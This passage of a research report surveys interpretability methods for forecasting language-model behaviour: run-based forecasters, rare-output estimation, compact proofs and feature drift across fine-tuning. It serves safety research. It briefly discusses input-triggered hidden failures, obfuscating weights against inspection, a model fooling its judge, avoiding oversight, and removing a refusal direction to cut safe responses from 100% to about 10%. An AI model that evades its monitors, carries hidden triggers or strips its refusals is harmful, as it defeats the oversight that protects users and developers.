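- how much removing each part of the question would change the answer

The training examples come from running the model repeatedly, with no human labelling. If six of nine other runs on a question gave the same answer as the first, the correct forecast is 0.67. Training took less than a day on four H200 chips.

Levy and colleagues scored the forecasts by rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. For Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster scored 0.740 on repeated answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.267 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.224 after reading the same reasoning. On the effect of removing part of the question, the forecaster scored 0.653, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.522 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.417. The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing the larger models needed.

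The forecaster's success depended on retraining the whole copy. For their other model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the researchers also tried leaving the copy unchanged and training only a small predictor on its activations, much like a probe. This predictor scored 0.475 on repeated answers, compared with 0.568 for the full forecaster. A network of the same design trained from random weights scored 0.477, so in this test the original model's activations gave a simple predictor no advantage over learning from the text alone.

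The forecasts transferred poorly to new types of question. A forecaster trained on factual claims and mathematics scored 0.005 at predicting whether OLMo would repeat its answers to logic puzzles, which is no better than guessing. Training it on logic puzzles for up to 600 more steps raised the score to 0.438. This extra training is quick, but it requires examples of the new questions and many runs of the model on each, which a developer can't collect for uses nobody has anticipated.

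### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

The AIMO competition, scheduled to launch in July 2026, tests whether any of these methods work on strong reasoning models. Each case consists of an olympiad problem, a model that solves it, and one type of change to the problem. The correct label is 0 if the model fails on most of the altered versions, and 1 otherwise.

Mathematicians write each solution as a short program, so changing the numbers in a problem automatically produces a new version with a known answer. Other changes reword the problem, rename its variables, add irrelevant facts or introduce typing errors. Štefánik and colleagues show that such changes can lower the success rates of even well-known commercial models. Rewording one problem reduced GPT-5.2's success rate from 100% to 60%, and adding typing errors to another reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. The researchers chose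 these examples to illustrate the effect, so typical drops may be smaller.

The organisers rank entries by accuracy, the share of cases they label correctly. They planned about 1,200 training cases from 150 problems and 240 hidden test cases from 30 problems, using at least eight models. Half the problems are new, so models can't have learned the answers to those from the internet. If the 240 test cases were independent, an accuracy of 60% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The real margin is wider because many cases share a problem or a model.

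Entries may spend an hour per problem on a machine with eight large GPUs, which is more time than most uses of a model would allow. A separate track for models with fewer than ten billion weights makes it practical to train sparse autoencoders or transcoders. The organisers leave out cases where the model's success or failure isn't clear-cut, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

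An entry can win without explaining anything, because the rules allow token probabilities and statistics from the model's outputs alone, as well as weights and activations. In the organisers' baselines, a classifier using the model's internal confidence signals as it generated its reasoning did better than the probe, although the margins of error overlapped. These baselines are the only scores published so far. On the competition's website, Štefánik and colleagues give 25 October as the deadline for entries and 11 December as the date of the workshop.

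### How far these tests are from a frontier model in use

Developers of frontier models can't easily repeat the bracket experiment, because it needed hundreds of models trained in nearly the same way and a company releases one new model at a time. Intermediate versions and fine-tuned variants might substitute, but they are far more alike than 15 models trained from different random starts. Li and colleagues also expect single attention heads to matter less in larger models, where a behaviour may depend on many heads at once.

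The researchers also knew in advance what could go wrong. The bracket models could follow either of two sensible rules, and each of Huang and colleagues' questions had one right answer. Someone who asks a frontier model to redesign a piece of software has no list of possible outcomes, so a researcher would first have to decide what counts as a failure and find enough examples to develop a prediction method.

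Counterfactual simulation also depends on first finding the mechanisms, which is the slow work described in earlier sections. Huang and colleagues took their explanations from published research, so their results don't include that time. Even with those explanations, copying a variable into ten familiar prompts takes about ten times as much computing as producing the original answer. That may be acceptable for a few high-stakes decisions, but not for every message a chat assistant handles.

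Outsiders also cannot access the weights of most leading models. The AIMO organisers could show that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail on some altered problems, but entrants who want to predict such failures from activations have to study open models.

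## Why a known mechanism may not give a reliable forecast

A researcher can correctly explain how a model takes a single step and still be unable to forecast what it will do over a whole task, or how often it will do something dangerous. Some obstacles are gaps in current tools that more work might close, but others would remain even if the researcher understood every weight.

### Errors over a long task

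Suppose an explanation lets us predict each step of an AI agent's work with 99% accuracy, and the agent takes 500 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of predicting every step correctly is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Raising that chance to 50% would require 99.86% accuracy per step, and raising it to 99% would require 99.998%, or one error in 50,000 steps.

The estimate of how often a forecast gets a whole task right depends heavily on the assumption that its errors at different steps are independent. Suppose the forecast is right about 99% of steps in tasks of 500 steps each. If all its errors fall in one task out of every hundred, it is right about 99% of whole tasks. If every task contains exactly five errors, it is never right about a whole task. Researchers therefore have to measure accuracy over whole tasks. Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues tested forecasts of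 single short answers, so their scores can't replace that measurement.

One error can also cause others. If a forecaster expects an agent to open one file but the agent opens another, the forecasts of later steps start from the wrong situation. A monitor that watches the agent and forecasts only the next step can recover from this, but a developer who makes the whole forecast before release can't.

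Many wrongly predicted steps don't matter, though. An agent fixing a bug may read the files in an unexpected order and still produce the same repair, and a developer who only wants to know whether it will delete data doesn't need the exact sequence. How well we can predict such outcomes depends on how good the tools are, but even very good tools will probably get some step of a long enough task wrong unless their error rate is zero.

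### Variation that the weights do not fix

A chat assistant normally picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. If the most likely token has a probability of 90% at every step, the assistant will pick it 100 times in a row in only about one run in 38,000. Developers can remove this variation by always taking the most likely token, but most products don't do this.

An agent's behaviour also depends on what its tools return and what its users write. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's account of the non-profit's plans, points out that researchers have to measure how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, because they can't work this out from the model.

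No explanation of the model can remove these limits, because the missing facts aren't in the weights. A perfect explanation could still give the probability of each action in each situation. A developer could combine those probabilities with measurements of how often each situation arises to forecast, for example, that the model will delete data in one task in 10,000, and that may be all the developer needs.

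### What a million clean tests allow

After a million random tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about three in a million, by the $3/n$ rule from the first section. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show that it is.

A better analysis of the same million results would not help much, so this limit applies in principle to anyone who only samples outputs. Someone who can look inside the model has more information. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that requires three things to be true of the output, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of all three is $10^{-18}$. Estimating that directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples, whereas estimating the three parts separately takes about three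 million.

This estimate again assumes that the three parts are independent. Suppose one input in a billion contains a trigger that makes all three true at once. Each part would still be true about once in a million inputs, so testing each part separately would give about the same results. But the catastrophe would happen a billion times as often as estimated. An explanation that missed the trigger would give a very precise and badly wrong answer, which is why Nanda's objection that researchers can't guarantee they have understood everything a neuron does matters in practice.

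### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether such estimates work on real but very small transformer language models, with one, two and four layers. For each of eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code ending in a colon, they asked how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction.

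To get reference values, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A token at the bottom of that range would appear only about four times, so its reference value is rough. The methods under test were limited to 65,536 runs, too few to expect most of these tokens to appear even once.

One family of methods, importance sampling, deliberately draws inputs that are more likely to cause the rare output, then corrects for having done so:

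$$\Pr(\text{output}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{output occurs on } x]\right]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the ordinary probability of input $x$, $q(x)$ is its probability under the new method of drawing inputs, and the last factor is 1 if the output occurs and 0 otherwise. If the new method makes certain inputs 10,000 times as common, and 1% of the draws are such inputs and cause the output, the estimate is $0.01 / 10{,}000$, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find promising inputs. One version scored the tokens at each position separately and worked better on the smaller models. Another changed an input one token at a time and worked better on the larger models, where combinations of tokens mattered more.

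Wu and Hilton also tried Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which, unlike importance sampling, doesn't have to find examples of the failure. It records the model's final activations on $n$ random inputs, splits each one into two parts, and pairs every first part with every second part to make $n^2$ artificial activations. Suppose an output occurs only when both parts have unusual values, and each of these values occurs once in 10,000 inputs. Among 65,536 inputs, about 6.5 will have the first value and 6.5 the second, and probably none will have both. But about 43 of the 4.3 billion artificial activations will have both, which gives an estimate of one in 100 million. This estimate is right if the two parts are independent.

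Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. This is a mixed result for interpretability, because importance sampling is close to red-teaming (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave) and needs no explanation of the model. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the other approach because a search can be infeasible. For example, if a model output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed to be impossible to reverse, nobody could find an input that produced a chosen code, but anyone could estimate that code's probability by treating the codes as random.

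Wu and Hilton's comparison also helped the methods by adjusting each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. They did this to avoid infinite penalties, which their score gives to any estimate of zero. The score also penalises an estimate that is ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one that is ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer wouldn't have the true probabilities, since those are what the developer is trying to find. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate.

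They also propose a new estimator, which reaches a rare event in stages. For example, it might split a one-in-a-million event into six stages, each with a one-in-ten probability given the last. It works through these stages among the model's possible activations instead of its inputs. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new estimator did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate, so a developer who fears missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it despite its lower accuracy.

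All these experiments concern a single token, in text whose tokens were drawn independently of one another. Wu and Hilton say the behaviour people worry about probably involves long stretches of text or actions in the outside world. Extending the methods that far is difficult with present tools, but nobody has shown that it is impossible.

### Estimating without running the model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since tried to avoid sampling altogether. The idea is easiest to see with one neuron. If its input $z$ follows a standard bell curve and its output is $\max(z, 0)$, the average output is exactly

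$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z,0)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$

An average over 10,000 random inputs would typically be wrong by about 0.006, while the formula gives the exact value in one line of arithmetic.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extend this to whole networks of MLP layers. They start with the distribution of the inputs and calculate, layer by layer, the averages of the activations, how the activations vary together, and how far their distributions depart from bell curves. On networks with 256 neurons per layer, their best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. When there were eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

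The approach helps most with rare events. The researchers estimated how often a neuron's input would exceed a high threshold, using a computing budget equivalent to 5,695 samples. Their method's typical error was below 30% for events as rare as about one in 570,000. It continued to outperform the alternatives down to probabilities of roughly one in 57 million.

The networks in these experiments had random weights, so they had learned nothing. The real goal is to make the methods work on trained networks, which AIcrowd calls "remarkably hard". AIcrowd and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are running a contest to improve the methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes, but it too is about random networks, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

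ARC's belief that the approach can extend to trained networks rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to this conjecture, every network has an explanation, roughly no larger than the network itself, that would let an estimator do at least as well as sampling. ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read such an explanation. A program would use it to calculate a failure rate, so researchers might get a reliable forecast without the kind of understanding that most interpretability researchers want.

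In one version of the conjecture, finding the explanation takes at most a constant multiple of the computing used to train the network. If so, a program could build the explanation during training and have it ready at release, which would remove the delay that affects every other method in this field. But according to the researcher who describes ARC's plans, ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding the structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate.

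### Proving how accurate a model is

Unlike an estimate, a proof can't be wrong without warning if its assumptions hold. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of tiny transformers into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their main experiment used 151 models, each with one layer and one attention head. The models read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

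The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to. Given 50, 49, 49 and 49, it would put about 53% of its attention on the 50. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

Running such a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs would prove its accuracy, but Gross and colleagues used the mechanism to write shorter proofs. Since the order of the numbers hardly matters, one proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and uses the results to bound the model's accuracy on the rest. Each proof consists of an argument that a certain calculation can never overstate the accuracy of any model of this design, and the result of that calculation on one model's weights.

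| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the whole explanation of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less. The proof in the second row takes about four million times less computing than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The proof in the last row is 16 times shorter still, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. Some other proofs of about that length guaranteed only 0.0003%, far below the 1.6% expected from random guessing. Across 102 kinds of proof, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and found signs that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees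 at a given length. *Evaluating Explanations (2025)* therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations.

### Why small unexplained errors accumulate

The guarantees fall short of the real accuracy because a proof has to hold in the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose a model has 100 unexplained parts, each of which can shift the score of a wrong answer by up to 0.1 in either direction. If the shifts are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. A right answer that leads by 5 will then almost always still score highest. But in the worst case, all the shifts raise the wrong answer's score, by 10 in total, so the proof can't guarantee that the right answer wins.

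Errors can also grow from layer to layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features (2026)* outlines how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. A bound of this kind has the form

$$\varepsilon_{\ell} \le K_{\ell}\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta_{\ell}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\ell}$ is the largest possible error after layer $\ell$, $K_{\ell}$ is the most that the layer can magnify an error, and $\delta_{\ell}$ is the new error from what the explanation misses there. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.01 of its own, the limit after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error from one layer. The real error may be tiny, but nobody has proved it.

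Unlike proofs, ARC's estimators generally presume that the unexplained parts of a network are independent, which gives useful numbers but no guarantee. A better explanation would shrink the errors in proofs, so the obstacle is partly a lack of good tools for finding explanations. But if some parts of a network have no structure to explain, as Gross and colleagues think possible, the obstacle would remain even with better tools.

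### What researchers have proved since

Progress since 2024 has been on narrow problems. Researchers have extended compact proofs to models that learned group operations, a type of abstract arithmetic. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* cites a 2025 result in which a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length. The paper also describes how to construct a proof from a crosscoder, but only in principle.

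In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from an observation about one prompt and prove that it holds for a bounded set of small changes to the input. For example, they can certify that the same few tokens keep receiving the most attention. This would help a researcher check whether an attention pattern is a fluke of one input. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside that set, and a proof about attention doesn't show that the model's answer is right. None of these results gives an upper limit on how often a commercial language model will fail.

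A guarantee also covers only what someone has defined formally. Gross and colleagues could easily define "outputs the largest of four numbers" and assume that every sequence was equally likely, but "never helps anyone do serious harm" has no formal definition. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model's verdict as the definition, for instance by asking GPT-4 whether code contains bugs. A proof would then show that GPT-4 rarely reports bugs, and ARC warns that a model smarter than its judge could learn to fool it. Barez and colleagues worry that guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A compact proof avoids one version of this problem, because gaps in the explanation make its guarantee weaker but not false. However, the guarantee still doesn't cover harms that the definition leaves out.

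### Whether running the model is the only exact forecast

Some computations appear to have no shortcut, a property Stephen Wolfram called computational irreducibility. As far as anyone knows, for example, the only way to find the SHA-256 hash of a text is to compute it. Applied to language models, the argument is that a model's answer to a hard problem depends on so many interacting steps that any exact forecast would have to repeat them. If so, someone who understood the mechanism would know what kind of calculation the model was doing but couldn't get the result any sooner.

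Irreducibility is a limit in principle on exact forecasts in the worst case. It is less damaging than it sounds, because a developer can run the model to see what it does. But the developer can't run it on every input it will meet, so it matters more whether we can predict its behaviour across many inputs without trying them all. Irreducibility doesn't settle whether we can.

Coarse properties are often predictable even when details aren't. ARC's example is the fraction of whole numbers up to $2^{30}$ that have an even number of prime factors. Checking whether one large number does may take a lot of work, but the fraction is close to a half. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play. They call this a bold claim, and their results on random networks are only slight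 evidence for it.

Some coarse properties are still hard to predict. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the SHA-256 hash of its input matches a secret value. On random inputs, the failure rate is practically zero, and anyone who understood the mechanism could calculate it. But a person who knows a matching input can cause the failure every time, and nobody else can feasibly find that input, even with the weights. An accurate forecast for ordinary use would therefore not protect against that person.

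An attacker could also hide the mechanism. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code for any feasible time reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If they are right, interpretability would be hopeless against weights scrambled this way, and no method can work on every possible network. ARC hopes to get around the problem by watching a model's structure form during training, which requires access that outsiders don't have. Ordinary training doesn't scramble weights on purpose, so today's models may still be explainable.

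### Yudkowsky's demand for predictions in advance

In October 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, asked for advance predictions of an AI's thoughts. That month, Cammarata argued that most neurons have one main job. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that even Yudkowsky would have to lower his estimate of the chance of doom. Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions on thezvi, thinks Yudkowsky did, but only slightly.

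It is reasonable to ask researchers for predictions in advance, but the difficulty depends on what they have to predict. Random sampling alone rules out reliably predicting every word of a model's reasoning. A researcher could instead record, before the model runs, an 80% chance that it will consider whether it is being tested. About 80 of every 100 such forecasts should come true, and they should be more accurate than forecasts by someone who has only read the model's earlier answers. Forecasts of the model's actions would be easier to check than forecasts of its thoughts, because researchers usually check what a model was "thinking" with another interpretability tool.

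Cammarata's essay offers some grounds for optimism. He compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each explanation narrows down what the neighbouring parts can be doing, and he expects larger models to have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. He also suggests that mapping a whole network may be easier than looking for something like "deception" directly, because we might not think to look for the parts that contribute to it. If so, the unexplained remainder, which causes problems for both estimates and proofs, should shrink faster as more of the network is mapped. But he calls the idea that mapping the network might be most of what we need "highly speculative", and a map of neurons still has to be turned into forecasts. ARC's estimators do make predictions in advance, without running the network, but so far they work well only on untrained networks with random weights.

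## Reusing an explanation when the model changes

A team that has explained one model may be able to reuse part of the explanation for the next. How much it can reuse depends on whether the next model is the same network after more training, a larger one from the same family, or a new design. It also depends on which part the team wants to reuse, because the list of heads in a circuit, the description of the steps those heads carry out and the labels on a set of features can go out of date independently.

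### The same model after more training

Pythia is a family of open models whose developers saved 154 copies of each model during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used a form of attribution patching to find circuits for four simple tasks in copies of the models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The heads in a circuit often changed during training. In the model with 160 million weights, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance stayed level.

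The steps of the explanation lasted longer than the particular heads that carried them out. For name-finding, the researchers ablated the heads responsible for each step and measured the damage as a share of the damage from ablating everything that could affect that step. The shares were generally above 50% and did not change sharply when heads swapped roles. When Nainani and colleagues changed the prompts instead of the model, the heads stayed the same, but the three-step rule gave wrong predictions.

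In 2024, other researchers tested whether sparse autoencoders still work after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. The Pythia study didn't cover this. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, an autoencoder trained on the base model accounted for 61% of the variation in activations, compared with 69% for one trained on the chat version. Both figures leave out the few activations with extreme values. The base model's autoencoder failed on the chat version of the first two-billion-weight Gemma, whose weights had changed more than usual during fine-tuning. For Mistral, training the base model's autoencoder on another 5 million tokens made it nearly as good as a new one trained on 800 million.

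*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from ordinary text to conversations raised the unexplained variation by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the new kind of text.

The old labels may not apply even when the reconstruction is good. Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13–17% of tokens on which the two versions' activations differed most. Each autoencoder uses 100 features at a time, and by their measure of overlap, only about 18 to 67 of those were the same in both versions. They call this feature drift, meaning that the features still describe the model but fire on different text.

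For example, researchers studying refusal in Gemma 2 2B listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, first for the base version and then for the chat version. The lists shared only five features. Combining the chat version's features into a single direction and removing it from the chat model's activations reduced the model's rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built from the base version's list reduced the rate only to about 70%. Someone who had labelled the features on the base model would have had little reason to connect most of the chat model's important features with refusal.

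Developers also compress models by removing weights. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), researchers removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B and kept using its original autoencoder. The unexplained variation rose from 1.1% to 2.4% when they chose the weights by one method, and to 7.7% with a cruder method that removed the smallest weights. The cruder method also reduced the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5, so an explanation that relied on the missing features would no longer work.

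### Studying only what changed

If further training changes only part of a model, a researcher can save time by studying only that part. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of its features. Researchers call the search for such changes model diffing. One of the main tools is the crosscoder, which, when used for this, is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once.

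Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths $f_j$ from both models' activations, then rebuilds each model's activations with its own directions:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

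Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $b$ is a constant. If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ has a length near zero and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ does not, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. One of these crosscoders had over 70,000 features. At one minute each, describing them all would take more than 1,160 hours. Describing only the 3,176 that looked most specific to the chat model would take about 53 hours.

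The original kind of crosscoder makes many shared features look chat-only. It labelled 3,176 features this way, but Minder and colleagues found that most of them were also present in the base model. The fault lies in its sparsity penalty, which adds this cost for each feature:

$$\lambda f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

The penalty can erase a weak direction. Suppose a feature with strength 1 contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.1 to the base model's, and $\lambda = 0.2$. The penalty shortens the chat direction to 0.9. But for a base direction of length $d$, the loss is $(0.1-d)^2 + 0.2d$, which is smallest at $d = 0$. The crosscoder then has no base direction for the feature, even though the base model uses it.

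The penalty is also the same whether the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one feature or splits it into two. A single feature with strength 1 and two directions of length 1 adds $2\lambda$, and two separate features, one for each model, add $\lambda$ each. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, one supposedly base-only and the other supposedly chat-only, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

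Their correction drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features, up to a fixed average number per token. Weak directions then incur no extra penalty, and a concept split in two counts as two features towards that number instead of one. To check the result, they measured how much of each feature to add to best match each model's activations. If the best amount is $\beta^{\text{base}}$ for the base model and $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ for the chat model, the ratio $\beta^{\text{base}} / \beta^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 for a chat-only feature and near 1 for a shared one. Most of the corrected crosscoder's chat-only features passed a stricter version of this check.

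Minder and colleagues tested whether these features explain the chat model's behaviour. They added the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a response, this closed 50% of the gap between the predictions those layers make from unmodified base activations and the chat model's own predictions. Adding the other half instead closed only 6%.

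Even with all its features, the crosscoder closed only 59% of the gap over full responses, so a diff can miss important changes. A diff also can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing one that now fires on different text. Galichin and colleagues found the second kind of change behind refusal.

### A larger model of the same family

The name-finding steps in the 160-million-weight Pythia model also appeared in versions up to 2.8 billion weights, with small differences, such as Duplicate Token Heads that only the larger models used. Circuit size also tended to grow with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. Researchers can therefore use an explanation of a small model to decide what to look for in a larger one, but they still have to find the parts.

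Features can sometimes move between sizes directly. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted a simple map from one model's residual stream to another's:

$$h_{\text{large}} \approx A\, h_{\text{small}} + b$$

A matrix $A$ maps a feature's direction $d$ in the small model to the direction $Ad$ in the large one. Starting from a transferred sparse autoencoder reduced the compute needed to train one on the larger model by up to 50%. Some types of feature transferred better than others, so a researcher still has to check the features they intend to use.

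Studying a small model can't help explain an ability that only a larger model has. The smaller version of Chinchilla did no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, so it probably had no circuit like the one Lieberum and colleagues studied in the full model.

### A model with a different design

GPT-2 small and Pythia come from different developers but complete the name-finding sentence by similar steps. However, copy suppression heads, which lower the probability of names that occur earlier in the text, suppress the right name in GPT-2 small and the wrong one in Pythia. Tigges and colleagues explain that in Pythia both names are already likely when the signal reaches these heads, and the heads suppress the name that occurs more often. Ablating them would improve GPT-2 small's performance on this task but worsen Pythia's.

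Most of the other evidence comes from single examples. For instance, researchers found that both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B get from Dallas to Austin through an intermediate step, Texas. All these models are transformers, and Barez and colleagues list transferring explanations to other kinds of network as an open problem.

Feature lists are hard to compare across model designs because they vary even on a single model. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, note that features differ from one training run to the next. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B over seven rounds, each time keeping the features that contributed most to the model's predictions. The autoencoders had about 65,000 features each, but only 197 features were selected repeatedly. A difference between two models' feature lists may therefore come from the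 autoencoders rather than the models.

### Training a model to be easier to explain

Researchers at OpenAI have instead tried to build a model that is easy to explain from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. They gradually kept fewer until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

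On simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which closes a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one, has nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The researchers spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits, though they had chosen ones that looked simple.

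Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the earlier tokens, and outputs two if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02. If the explanation is right, the model should close a long nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the explanation also predicted a failure in models the researchers hadn't analysed.

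Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match frontier models. They are also hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Within that range, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can explain many individual weights, which they can't do in dense models.

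A sparse model may still help explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test, on predicting colons. To save computing on larger models, they suggest covering only a narrow subject, such as deception.

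### What Gemma Scope 2 saves

Teams that use shared tools don't have to train their own, which can take thousands of H100 hours. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's tools for Gemma 3. The set, which anyone can download, has sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of five models that range from 270 million to 27 billion weights. According to Endigest, an AI-generated summary of Google DeepMind's announcement, the whole project stored about 110 petabytes of data.

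The team reused its own work where it could. It made the autoencoders for the chat models by fine-tuning those for the base models, and it built multi-layer tools from single-layer ones. But it trained the single-layer tools for Gemma 3 from random starting weights, although it had already released a set for Gemma 2. The new generation of models therefore still required new autoencoders, whose features needed new labels.

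Cross-layer transcoders, the tools that take the most compute to train, are available only for the two smallest models. Anyone tracing an answer in the 27-billion-weight model has to use single-layer transcoders or train their own cross-layer ones. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, so outsiders can't count on a similar set for every later model.

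### Checking whether an old explanation still holds

These checks begin with the quickest:

1. Run the original prompts on the new model. If the behaviour has gone, the old explanation no longer applies.
2. If the new model is a further-trained version of the old one, repeat the original ablations on the same parts. If they have no effect, look for other parts that do the same job before rejecting the described steps. In a larger or redesigned model, start with that search, because head and layer numbers don't correspond.
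3. Check whether each part still pushes the answer in the same direction.
4. If the explanation uses features, measure the autoencoder's unexplained variation on the kind of text the new model will handle, and compare it with the figure for the old model.
5. Read passages that now activate the important features, even if the reconstruction is good, and correct any labels that no longer fit.
6. Before treating a difference between feature lists as a change in the model, train a second autoencoder on the old model to see how much the lists differ by chance.
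7. Use the explanation to predict a surprising failure on a new input, as with the long nested list, then run the new model. If the prediction is wrong, don't rely on the explanation for other forecasts until the cause is clear.

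## Choosing what to explain before a release

A team with three weeks before a release doesn't have time to explain a new model as a whole or study every behaviour separately. It can start a general account that it won't finish, or try to answer one question that bears on the release.

Explaining a specific behaviour before a release is worthwhile only if the explanation could change a decision. Suppose a model disobeys an instruction during testing. If the developer plans to add a safeguard and release the model whatever the reason, it can investigate the reason after the release. If the developer would release a model that had misread the instruction but not one that was avoiding oversight, it needs the explanation before it decides.

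By the end of 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had moved towards narrower questions. DeepMind's team did so after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

### A simple probe against a sparse autoencoder

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, at first mainly trying to make their reconstructions more accurate. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he learned little from the first half of 2024 because he couldn't tell from a better reconstruction score whether the tool was useful for anything.

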